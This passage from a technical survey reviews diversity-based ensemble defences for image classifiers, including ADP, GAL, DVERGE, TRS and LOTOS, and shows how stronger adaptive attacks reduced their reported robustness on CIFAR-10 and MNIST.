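With ADP, the ensemble's error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 6.78% to 6.56%, a difference of 22 images in 10,000 and small enough to be chance. The individual members' average error rose from about 8.5% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, their average error rose by almost four points, to 39.6%, while the ensemble's fell from 30.35% to 29.80%. ADP therefore makes the members less accurate, but combining their predictions makes up for the loss. Abe and colleagues list ADP among the methods that have been shown to help only with small networks, so an ensemble of larger networks might not make up for it.

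The gains under attack were much larger. The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. PGD used ten steps of size ε/10, and FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) used a single step of size ε.

| Test set and attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
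| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 50.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.005 | 26.6% | not tested | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 11.7% | not tested | 18.3% |

A perturbation budget of 0.01 is about a third of the usual one on CIFAR-10, and an attack with only ten small steps is weak. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the 48.4% accuracy to zero at the same ε.

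Most of the improvement comes from the entropy term. At ε = 0.01 it accounts for 20 of the 25 points, and the log-diversity term adds the other five. Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term alone also makes the ensemble far more diverse than ordinary training does, since it lets the members differ. So the 20 points could still be due to diversity.

They could also be due to smoothing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a single CIFAR-10 network with heavy label smoothing and no other defence. Its accuracy was about 75% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with zero for the same design without smoothing. Under an attack that chose varied starting points and restarted 20 times, the smoothed network's accuracy was 0.15%. The false robustness became marked once the target for the true class fell below roughly 0.73. With α =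 2 and three members, the equation in Theorem 2 gives a value of 0.59 for the true class, well below that level, though Fu and colleagues used a larger network and a larger ε.

Pang and colleagues' results for five members fit this suspicion. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, going from three members to five raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy from 23.4% to 37.4% but lowered that of the ADP ensemble from 48.4% to 44.2%. If diversity were doing the work, two more diverse members should not hurt. But α stayed at 2, and with five members the equation puts the true class at 0.75, so the smoothing is weaker. (Five does not divide nine either, so Corollary 1 no longer holds exactly.)

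ADP can be combined with adversarial training, and Pang and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. At ε = 0.02, an ensemble adversarially trained on PGD examples scored 32.8% under PGD, and 36.2% with ADP added. But when the adversarial training used FGSM examples instead, the combination scored 26.7%, less than the 30.4% of ADP alone. It would be odd for adversarial training to reduce real robustness, even with single-step FGSM examples. More likely, the 30.4% was too high because PGD missed some adversarial examples that existed.

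Pang and colleagues attribute the weaker gains on CIFAR-100 to a numerical problem. With a hundred classes, the probabilities that the regulariser has to arrange become tiny. At the optimum for α = 2, each member assigns a probability of about 0.02 to each of 33 wrong classes, compared with 0.14 to each of three on CIFAR-10. They suggest dividing the logits by a constant during training, which would raise these probabilities, and removing the constant at test time. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) proposes instead that each member becomes good at a subset of classes and neglects the others, which does more harm when there are many classes. Minimising the loss does not require this specialisation, since at the optimum all members give the true class the same probability, but the members' accuracy did fall most on CIFAR-100.

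### From different predictions to different weaknesses

The case for ADP depends on inferring what members will predict on an altered image from what they predict on an unaltered one, but the loss does not guarantee that this inference holds.

An ensemble can still be wrong when each member predicts a different wrong class. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of cat to 0.1 in all three members, and each now gives 0.6 to a different class (plane, deer or truck). The average is 0.1 for cat and at least 0.2 for each of those three. An untargeted attacker only needs to lower the probability of cat in every member, and adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training does not teach any member to keep that probability high when it falls in the others.

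Nor does disagreement at the original image determine where the gradients point. Consider two of the three ideal members from Corollary 1, and suppose that near this image their logits differ only by constants. The two then respond to every small change in the picture in exactly the same way, and only their starting points differ. The gradient of the first member's cross-entropy is

$$-0.3\,\nabla z_{\text{cat}} + 0.1\,(\nabla z_{\text{plane}} + \nabla z_{\text{car}} + \nabla z_{\text{bird}})$$

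and the second member's is the same with deer, dog and frog in the brackets. If the gradients of the ten logits are orthogonal to one another and equally long, the cosine between the two members' loss gradients is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2} = 0.75$$

The diversity score is 1, the maximum, yet the members' gradients point in much the same direction. With a hundred classes and three members, each member has 33 wrong classes of its own, and the cosine similarity between their gradients rises to 0.97. Real networks won't match these assumptions, but the regulariser allows this arrangement because it depends only on the probabilities at the training images. The theorem in *TRS* requires dissimilar gradients and smooth models to limit transfer, and ADP constrains neither.

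Perhaps networks can only learn such different predictions by learning different features, in which case their weaknesses would differ too. When Pang and colleagues plotted the members' internal features in two dimensions, the ordinary members looked alike and the ADP members did not, though such a plot shows nothing about gradients. Their transfer matrices for CIFAR-10 are more direct evidence. They attacked each member at ε = 0.05 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on every other member, using untargeted and targeted versions of both PGD and a variant that adds momentum. In all four cases, fewer attacks transferred between ADP members than between ordinary ones.

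Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) repeated the measurement with a longer attack in *DVERGE*, which introduced a rival method. They trained their own ADP ensemble of three ResNet-20s, took 1,000 test images that every member labelled correctly, and ran PGD on each member with 50 steps and five random starts, at ε = 0.03. Although ADP may well reduce transfer compared with ordinary training, as Pang and colleagues found, between 60% and 70% of the attacks on one member still fooled another.

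## What happened when diverse ensembles were attacked directly?

Transfer rates measure how often an attack on one member of an ensemble also fools the others. A white-box attacker can instead build one loss from all the members and follow its gradient. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did this to three combined defences, two years before ADP appeared, to test whether several weak defences add up to a strong one.

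### Combinations of weak defences

The first defence, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each should remove changes that the other misses. The defence's inventors reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against attackers who were unaware of it.

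The second defence consists of 21 classifiers for handwritten digits. One is a generalist trained on all ten digits. The others are specialists, two for each digit. One of the two is trained on the digits that attacks most often confuse with that digit, and the other is trained on the rest. If the classifiers disagree, the system treats the image as suspect. For the third defence, He and colleagues combined three published detectors of adversarial examples that were not designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

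Their attack looks for the smallest successful change instead of working within a fixed budget. Against the specialists, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_j J\big(F_j(x'), t\big)$$

where J is a penalty that shrinks as classifier F_j moves towards the target class t, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The sum runs over every classifier that knows class t, so each step works against all of them at once. The attacks on the other two defences also took the whole system into account. Reducing the colours leaves no usable gradient, so for feature squeezing they followed the gradients of the other two branches and checked each intermediate image against the complete detector.

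All three defences failed. The table gives the average L2 size of the successful changes.

| Defence | Test set | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

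He and colleagues call all these changes small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a change of 0.601, spread evenly, moves each colour value by less than 3 levels out of 255. The 4.76 change is harder to call small, since it is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white.

Oddly, the combined detector on CIFAR-10 was easier to fool than colour reduction alone. Nearly any image that gets past the combined detector should also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so the distance of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is probably too high, and a better attack on it would have found adversarial examples closer to the original images.

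The specialists come closest to a diverse ensemble. Any target digit belongs to exactly one specialist in each pair, so the attacker has to fool ten specialists and the generalist. In the linear example with orthogonal gradients, fooling all 11 members took 3.32 times the L2 distance needed to fool one. For the specialist ensemble, the ratio was 1.81. Even that may be too high, because the single-model distance of 1.38 seems to come from an untargeted attack, which is easier than a targeted one.

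He and colleagues attributed the weakness of the three detectors to transfer, but their figures only partly support this. Two of the detectors are networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and the third flags images whose internal features look unusual. Attacks on either trained detector fooled the third more than 90% of the time, while attacks on the third fooled the trained ones only about 20% of the time. The joint attack still needed a change of only 0.18, so low transfer in one direction gave little protection.

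### How ADP fell from 48% to zero

Tramèr and colleagues examined three later ensembles that they considered the strongest of their kind, including ADP. They saw nothing in ADP's training loss that would encourage gradient masking, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work. They also found several oddities in Pang and colleagues' tables.

At ε = 0.02, the adversarially trained ensemble beat ADP under PGD, by 32.8% to 30.4%. But ADP led under the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, by 31.0% to 27.8%, and under a variant with momentum, by 35.9% to 32.7%. It would be surprising if ADP were really more robust, since its ensemble had never trained on an adversarial example.

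BIM also tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. At ε = 0.01, BIM reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy to 18.5%, compared with 23.4% for PGD. The step size can explain this. Each attack took ten steps of ε/10, so no colour value could move more than ε. BIM starts at the clean image, so it can just reach the edge of the budget. PGD starts at a random point, and a value that starts at −ε can only get back to zero. Even if every gradient sign stayed the same throughout, PGD would use only three quarters of the budget on average.

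Pang and colleagues had tried many attacks, but BIM, PGD and the momentum variant are so alike that where one fails the others usually fail too. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that none of them had converged, meaning that the loss would have kept rising with more steps. They took the released weights of the strongest ADP ensemble and strengthened the attack a little at a time, at ε = 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy of the ADP ensemble |
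|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size lets a value cross the whole permitted range in ten steps, and this change alone removed 22 points. Using more than 250 steps made no further difference. Running PGD properly and repeating it therefore accounts for 41 of the 48 points.

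The attacker could change each colour value by only about two and a half levels out of 255, about a third of the usual budget, and still fooled the ensemble on every image.

Lack of convergence may be only part of the explanation. If an attack is still improving at its two-hundredth step with so small a budget, the loss surface is probably hard to optimise over. ADP's entropy term, like heavy label smoothing, may have made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

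### Approaching from the misclassified side

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes the Brendel and Bethge attack, which finally broke ADP. The attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, often one far from the clean image, and moves back towards the clean image. PGD instead starts near the clean image and moves outwards until the label changes.

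It first searches along the straight line between the two images for the decision boundary. It then moves along the boundary towards the clean image x. At each step, with the attack currently at x̃, it looks for the move δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|x - \tilde{x} - \delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top \delta = c, \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r$$

and keeps every pixel value in its valid range. Here b is the gradient of the margin between the true class and its nearest rival, and c is the change in that margin needed to land on the boundary. The limit r keeps the move short enough for a flat approximation of the boundary to hold.

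Suppose an image has two pixels, changed by amounts u and v, and the label flips once 2u + v reaches 2. The attack might reach the decision boundary at u = 0, v = 2, an L-infinity distance of 2 from the clean image. Moving along the boundary to u = 0.5, v = 1 reduces the distance to 1. The distance is smallest at u = v = 0.67, where it is 0.67. The attack succeeds if this distance is within ε.

The attack's advantage comes from where it computes gradients. Near a clean image, a confident network's loss can be almost flat, which gives PGD little gradient to follow. On the decision boundary, the true class and a competing class have equal scores, and Brendel and colleagues expect gradients to be most reliable there. In their untargeted L-infinity tests, the attack lowered accuracy by 14 points more than PGD on an ordinary ImageNet network and by 11 points more on an adversarially trained digit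 classifier. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the difference was only 0.1 points.

Against ADP, Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the budget under test. They then took 20 steps along the boundary.

### Error-correcting output codes

Another way to make ensemble members differ is to train them on different classification tasks. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami did this by adapting the codes that protect messages on a noisy line. They assign each class a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and train networks to output its bits. One bit might be +1 for cats, ships and trucks and −1 for every other class. The system compares the combined outputs with each codeword and chooses the class whose codeword matches best.

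Their main CIFAR-10 ensemble uses 32-bit codewords, and four separate networks supply eight bits each. Any two codewords differ in 16 places. If all the outputs are close to +1 or −1, an attacker has to flip at least eight of them before another class matches equally well. Each bit divides the classes differently and the bits come from separate networks, so one perturbation should seldom flip that many.

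Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0% for an adversarially trained network with 17 times as many parameters. They argued that the defence did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell quickly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of that size can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all images identical and reduces a ten-class classifier to about 10% accuracy, so the original attack was not working.

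The fault was in the code, which passed each raw output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into a fixed range. It then took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm to compute the loss. The standard sigmoid turns an output of 20 into 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope of the sigmoid there is then exactly zero, and so is any gradient that passes through it. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 has the same effect.

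Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that compares the class scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20% at ε = 0.031. To find the remaining adversarial examples, they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points. They also counted an attack as successful if any of its 100 steps produced an adversarial example, even if a later step lost it. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

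The last of these measures matters more often than one might expect. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned only the final image, discarding successes from earlier steps.

A separate group, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), also beat the codes in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*. They gave every bit its own network, which should make the members more independent. Their attack pushes the raw outputs, before the squeezing function, towards the codeword of a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10 it reached the chosen class for 98.6% of images. An established attack on an ordinary network did so for every image, and the signal-to-noise figures imply that fooling the coded ensemble took image changes about a fifth larger. On MNIST the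 new attack succeeded on 72.3% of images, compared with only 78% for the established attack on the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues call the gain in security "a minor one".

### EMPIR's mixed-precision vote

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combined networks that store numbers at different precisions. Low-precision networks had appeared harder to attack but were less accurate on clean images, so a vote between the two kinds might be both robust and accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had one ordinary 32-bit network and two that round their weights and internal signals to two or four bits. It predicts the class with the most votes. Because the low-precision networks need few resources, running the ensemble takes less than 25% more resources than running a single full-precision network.

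EMPIR's reported gain was large under some attacks but slight under PGD. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy under PGD was 13.55%, compared with 10.69% for a single full-precision network. The single network's accuracy should have raised doubts about the attack, since an effective one reduces ordinary networks to zero accuracy at a third of that ε.

A vote has no gradient of its own, so an attacker has to choose a substitute. Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning class. Once the attack fools a member, that member drops out of the average, so the next step can undo the success. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

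They knew that this average does not always match the vote. If two members give truck 0.55 and cat 0.45, and the third is certain of cat, the vote goes to truck, but the average is 0.63 for cat and 0.37 for truck. They had planned to design a better loss if the simple one failed, but did not need to.

### Different faults in the original tests

The three ensembles looked robust for different reasons, and a remedy for one test would not have repaired the others.

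| Defence | Reported accuracy | After a stronger attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 | Attacks stopped before they converged |
| Error-correcting codes | 57.4% at ε = 0.031 | under 5% at ε = 0.031 | Rounding destroyed the gradient |
| EMPIR | 13.55% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | No strong attack on all members together |

Pintor and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks that have no usable gradient from attacks that have one but use it badly, and they cite ADP's ten-step PGD as an example of the second kind. More steps would not have helped against the error-correcting codes, because an attack with a zero gradient never moves. ADP had no such numerical fault. EMPIR's own code already included a way to pass gradients through the rounding steps, but the original attack did not take all three members into account.

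Although the Brendel and Bethge attack did not exist when Pang and colleagues first published, running the existing PGD attack for longer and repeating it would have reduced their ensemble's accuracy from 48.4% to 7%.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups that proposed the thirteen defences in their study, including mixup inference, and offered to share code or adversarial examples. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

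These results apply only to the particular models tested. Tramèr and colleagues say that other versions of these techniques may well improve robustness, but that any such claim needs support from a strong adaptive evaluation. For ADP, they attacked the plain ensemble and not the version that Pang and colleagues had combined with adversarial training. They reduced the plain ensemble's accuracy to zero, but did not test whether diversity can add robustness when the members are already robust.

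## Do later methods of training diverse ensembles hold up?

ADP makes the members of an ensemble disagree in their predictions on ordinary images, but their gradients can still point the same way. Four later methods target properties more directly involved in the attack: the gradients, the fragile features behind them, the smoothness of the members, or the directions that each layer amplifies. All four reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between members, but surviving an attack on all the members at once has proved much harder.

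### GAL: pointing the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, train the members' loss gradients to point in different directions, ideally opposite ones, so that a change which harms one member helps another. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) compares the gradients of every pair of members a and b:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big)$$

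J_a is the loss of member a. Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus λ times GAL. A larger λ makes the members' gradients less aligned but lowers clean accuracy.

Kariyappa and Qureshi really wanted to lower the highest cosine between any two members. But a maximum responds to only one pair at a time, which makes training slow, so they replaced it with this smooth approximation. The approximation is loose, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With three members, GAL is 2.10 if all the gradients are identical and 1.10 if they are orthogonal. If two are identical and the third points the opposite way, GAL is 1.24. By this measure the ensemble is nearly as diverse as an orthogonal one, yet the first two members do nothing to protect each other. (The lowest possible value is 0.60, with the three gradients 120 degrees apart.)

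Yang and colleagues trained a GAL ensemble of three ResNet-20s and found that more than 80% of attacks transferred between the first and second members.

GAL also requires a change to the networks' activation function. The usual one, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative input, so its slope there is zero and the loss gradient contains many zeros. GAL multiplies the entries of one gradient by those of another, and training gets no signal wherever a product is zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

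The original evaluation of GAL ensembles used only transfer attacks, built on a separately trained ensemble of the same design. With five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.03, the most damaging of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble with 50.0%. Tripling ε reduced these figures to 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL training also lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

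An attacker who has the weights does far better. Yang and colleagues trained their own five-member GAL ensembles and attacked them with 50-step PGD, which left 32.2% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 0.5% at ε = 0.03. In *TRS*'s tests, a GAL ensemble kept only 8.3% accuracy at ε = 0.01.

### DVERGE: learning from another member's weaknesses

Yang and colleagues had the same aim as Kariyappa and Qureshi, but looked for shared weaknesses in the features the members learn. Their method, DVERGE, tests whether the non-robust features that influence one member also influence another.

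Take a training photograph x of a ship and another, x_s, of a cat. DVERGE changes the cat picture, within a budget ε, until some layer l of member i responds to it much as it responds to the ship:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_z \big\|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The result still looks like a cat to a person, but member i should now call it a ship. If member j calls it a ship too, the two share a weakness. Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding member j for a high loss on the label "ship". That loss has no upper limit, so training could keep raising it and never settle. They instead train member j to give the right answer, "cat":

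$$\min_{f_j} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i \neq j} L_{f_j}\big(x'_i, y_s\big)$$

The members take turns, each updating its weights once per batch, and the layer is chosen at random for each pass through the data. Training starts from ordinary networks and uses a larger ε than the attacks it is meant to stop, 0.07 for ensembles of three and 0.05 for ensembles of five or eight. With a small ε, the altered cat reproduces the ship's features less exactly.

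DVERGE's training is close to adversarial training, except that each member trains only on attacks against the other members. A member can therefore keep using non-robust features, as long as they differ from those of the other members. This is why DVERGE keeps clean accuracy above 90%.

It reduces transfer between ensemble members. At ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member of a three-member ensemble fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. It was less effective against white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, under PGD with 50 steps and five random starts, along with the training time on one graphics card.

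| Training method | Hours | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 93.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 2.0 | 92.8% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 7.5 | 88.3% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 10.5 | 91.3% | 37.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 11.5 | 77.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |

A joint attack fools the DVERGE ensemble on nearly every image, even at the budget where almost no attack transfers from one member to another. This is roughly what the linear example with three members suggested. DVERGE takes almost as long to train as an adversarially trained model, but its clean accuracy is 14 points higher.

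Adding members helps. With eight members, DVERGE kept 56.5% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 10.7% at ε = 0.03, while an ensemble of eight adversarially trained members kept 70.9% and 48.9%.

Some of DVERGE's white-box robustness probably comes from its individual members rather than their diversity. Yang and colleagues trained versions that always took the features from the same layer. Features from deep layers gave lower transfer between members, while features from shallow layers made each member harder to fool on its own. The shallow version was the more robust ensemble despite the higher transfer between its members, with 39.3% accuracy at ε = 0.01 against 31.0% for one of the deep versions.

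Low transfer is also hard to achieve between every pair of members at once. In one ensemble of five, trained with ε = 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second member fooled the fourth. This ensemble was more accurate than one trained with ε = 0.05 under transfer attacks from outside the ensemble (66.5% versus 57.2%), but less accurate under white-box attacks at ε = 0.01 (42.3% versus 48.9%).

Yang and colleagues avoided the mistakes in ADP's original tests. They raised the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000, which lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They also compared white-box attacks with transfer attacks. At ε = 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack but 0.4% under the transfer attack. The white-box attack should be the stronger of the two, so this reversal is a sign of gradient masking. DVERGE did not show it.

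### TRS: adding smoothness

As the saw-blade example showed, orthogonal gradients are not enough. The training method in *TRS* therefore penalises two things in each pair of members F and G, the similarity of their gradients and the size of those gradients:

$$\lambda_a \,\big|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \delta} \Big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} \ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} \ell_G\|_2\Big)$$

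Unlike GAL, *TRS* takes the absolute value of the cosine between gradients. Minimising the plain cosine would make opposite gradients ideal, and *TRS* argues that two models with opposite gradients contradict each other rather than being diverse. Minimising the absolute value makes perpendicular gradients ideal.

For each training image x, the second term uses PGD to find the point x̂ within a distance δ of x where the gradients are largest, and training then shrinks the gradients there. A version that penalised the gradients only at x kept 15.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 50.5% for the full method.

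In the same test, DVERGE kept 37.1% accuracy. At ε = 0.02, the TRS ensemble's lead was smaller, 15.1% to 10.5%. Under the single-step FGSM attack at ε = 0.02, DVERGE led by 63.8% to 44.2%. This reversal doesn't count in DVERGE's favour, because its accuracy falls by 53 points when the attacker takes fifty steps instead of one, while the TRS ensemble's falls by 29.

*TRS* also used stronger attacks on MNIST, including the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. Under the cross-entropy version, the TRS ensemble kept 91.7% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 82.8% at ε = 0.15, while the DVERGE ensemble kept 63.2% and 26.1%. The larger ε is only half the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

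It is harder to say how much of this robustness comes from diversity. Small gradients near the training images make even a single network harder to fool, and the search for the worst nearby point resembles the inner step of adversarial training. *TRS* reports that both terms contribute. But the comparison between penalising gradient size at one point, across a neighbourhood and not at all keeps the cosine term in every case, so it measures what smoothness adds to low similarity. A single network trained for smoothness might get much of the same benefit.

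### MORA: ignoring members that are already fooled

An attack can run for a thousand steps, converge and still miss adversarial examples because it maximises the wrong loss. Diverse ensembles make this likely. The obvious way to attack all the members together is to add up their cross-entropies and follow the gradient of the total.

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of three members on a two-class problem. After some steps of an attack, the members give the right class probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.95. The attack has fooled the first member, but the average is 0.53, so the ensemble is still right. Now suppose the first two members have opposite gradients, so that a step which lowers the first member's logit for the right class by 1 raises the second's by 1, and vice versa. Neither step changes the third member's output.

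| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 3.56 |
| Step that harms member 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 4.23 |
| Step that harms member 2 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 3.16 |

The attacker who maximises total loss takes the step in the second row, which raises the ensemble's confidence in the right answer, even though the step in the third row would have made it misclassify the input.

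The problem is that cross-entropy gives more weight to members that the attack has already fooled. A member's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its probability for the right class. Member 1, with p = 0.05, therefore has a weight of 0.95, while member 2, with p = 0.60, has a weight of 0.40. When their gradients point in opposite directions, the attack follows member 1's, although that member is already fooled. Lowering member 1's probability for the right class from 0.05 to 0.02 raises its loss by almost 1, but lowers the ensemble's average probability for that class by only 0.01.

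Taking the loss of the averaged probabilities only partly helps. Each member's weight is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. A member at 0.01 therefore gets the same weight as one at 0.99, even though the first can lower the average of three members by at most another 0.003 and the second by up to 0.33. If the ensemble takes a majority vote, pushing an already fooled member further has no effect. Pushing it further is worthwhile only when the ensemble averages raw logits, because its very low score then offsets the others' high ones.

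*MORA* (2022) introduced an attack that adjusts the members' weights as it runs, giving zero weight to members it has already fooled. In the example, the attack therefore targets member 2 and takes the step in the third row. *MORA* gives two reasons why earlier attacks overestimated the robustness of diverse ensembles: the members mask their gradients, and gradients that training has pushed apart cancel when the attacker adds them up. The second problem gets worse as training separates the gradients further, because more of them cancel in a plain sum.

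The new attack worked against ensembles that combine their members by averaging probabilities, averaging logits or voting. Its targets included ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS ensembles. It reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences to zero or nearly zero at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, which is about two thirds of the usual budget, and at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The PGD attacks in the original papers had left TRS with 15.1% accuracy and DVERGE with up to 26.3% at the same ε on CIFAR-10.

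The result for TRS needs some caution. *MORA* retrained that ensemble, and the retrained version labels only about 70% of unaltered images correctly, so it may not match the one that *TRS* tested. The result for DVERGE is more instructive, because Yang and colleagues had shown that their PGD attack converged.

### LOTOS: members that react less also react alike

The finding that a lower Lipschitz constant makes attacks transfer more often first appeared in *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024), which also proposed a remedy. The paper demonstrated the effect in ensembles of three ResNet-18s by clipping every layer, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input.

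They explain the higher transfer rate with an inequality. Suppose the loss of both models changes by at most L per unit of distance, and an attack on model F moves each image by at most ε. Write R_F and R_G for the two models' average losses. Then

$$\big|R_F(\text{attacked}) - R_G(\text{attacked})\big| \;\le\; 2L\epsilon + \big|R_F(\text{clean}) - R_G(\text{clean})\big|$$

If two models have equal clean losses and ε = 0.1, their losses on attacked images can differ by up to 2 when L = 10 but by only 0.4 when L = 2, because a smaller L limits how much the attack can change each model's loss.

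The inequality caps the difference, but the models can agree either because the attack fools both or because it fools neither. With a small L, the attack cannot raise F's own loss by much either, so both models may still classify the image correctly. A higher transfer rate also doesn't necessarily mean that both models fail more often, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues define it as the share of *successful* attacks on F that also fool G. Suppose attacks fool an ordinary network on 90% of images and half of these transfer, so that both networks fail on 45%. If, after clipping, attacks fool the network on 40% of images and three quarters of them transfer, the transfer rate rises from 50% to 75%, but both networks fail on only 30% of images.

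This removes most of the apparent conflict with *TRS*, which recommends smoother members and counts an attack as transferring only as a share of all images. (The two also mean different things by smoothness: one limits how fast the output changes, the other how fast the gradient does.)

Their remedy, LOTOS, makes the corresponding layers of different members amplify different directions. Let A and B be the weight matrices of the same layer in two members. Let v₁, v₂, … be the directions that A stretches most and v′₁, v′₂, … those that B stretches most, all of length one. The penalty for this layer is

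$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \Big(\max\big(0, \|A v'_i\| - m\big) + \max\big(0, \|B v_i\| - m\big)\Big)$$

where m is the length the layer may produce without penalty and the weights w_i never increase from one direction to the next. Suppose m = 0.5. If A stretches B's favourite direction to a length of 0.9, the layer pays 0.4 times the weight, and if A shrinks it to 0.3 the layer pays nothing. For the convolutional layers of image networks, a small k is enough in theory, so the extra cost is slight. The members need not share a design, which several earlier methods require.

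The idea is sound for the first layer, because both networks receive the same image and a direction corresponds to the same pattern of pixels in each. Deeper layers receive each network's own internal features, which are numbered arbitrarily. Suppose we copy a network, renumber the channels between two of the copy's layers, and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. The copy still computes the same function and has the same adversarial examples, yet the penalty between the two networks may drop from high to low. So a low penalty in the deeper layers does not guarantee different weaknesses, much as a high ADP score did not guarantee different gradients.

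LOTOS raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points against black-box attacks. Combined with earlier methods for training robust ensembles, it added up to 10.7 points. The attacker did not have the models' weights, so these gains are not evidence that LOTOS withstands the kind of joint attack that defeated the earlier ensembles.

### What diversity adds to adversarial training

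Even if diversity alone gives little white-box protection at the usual budget, it might still help when the members are already robust. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the DVERGE loss to adversarial training. The table gives white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same PGD attack as before.

| Training | Members | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
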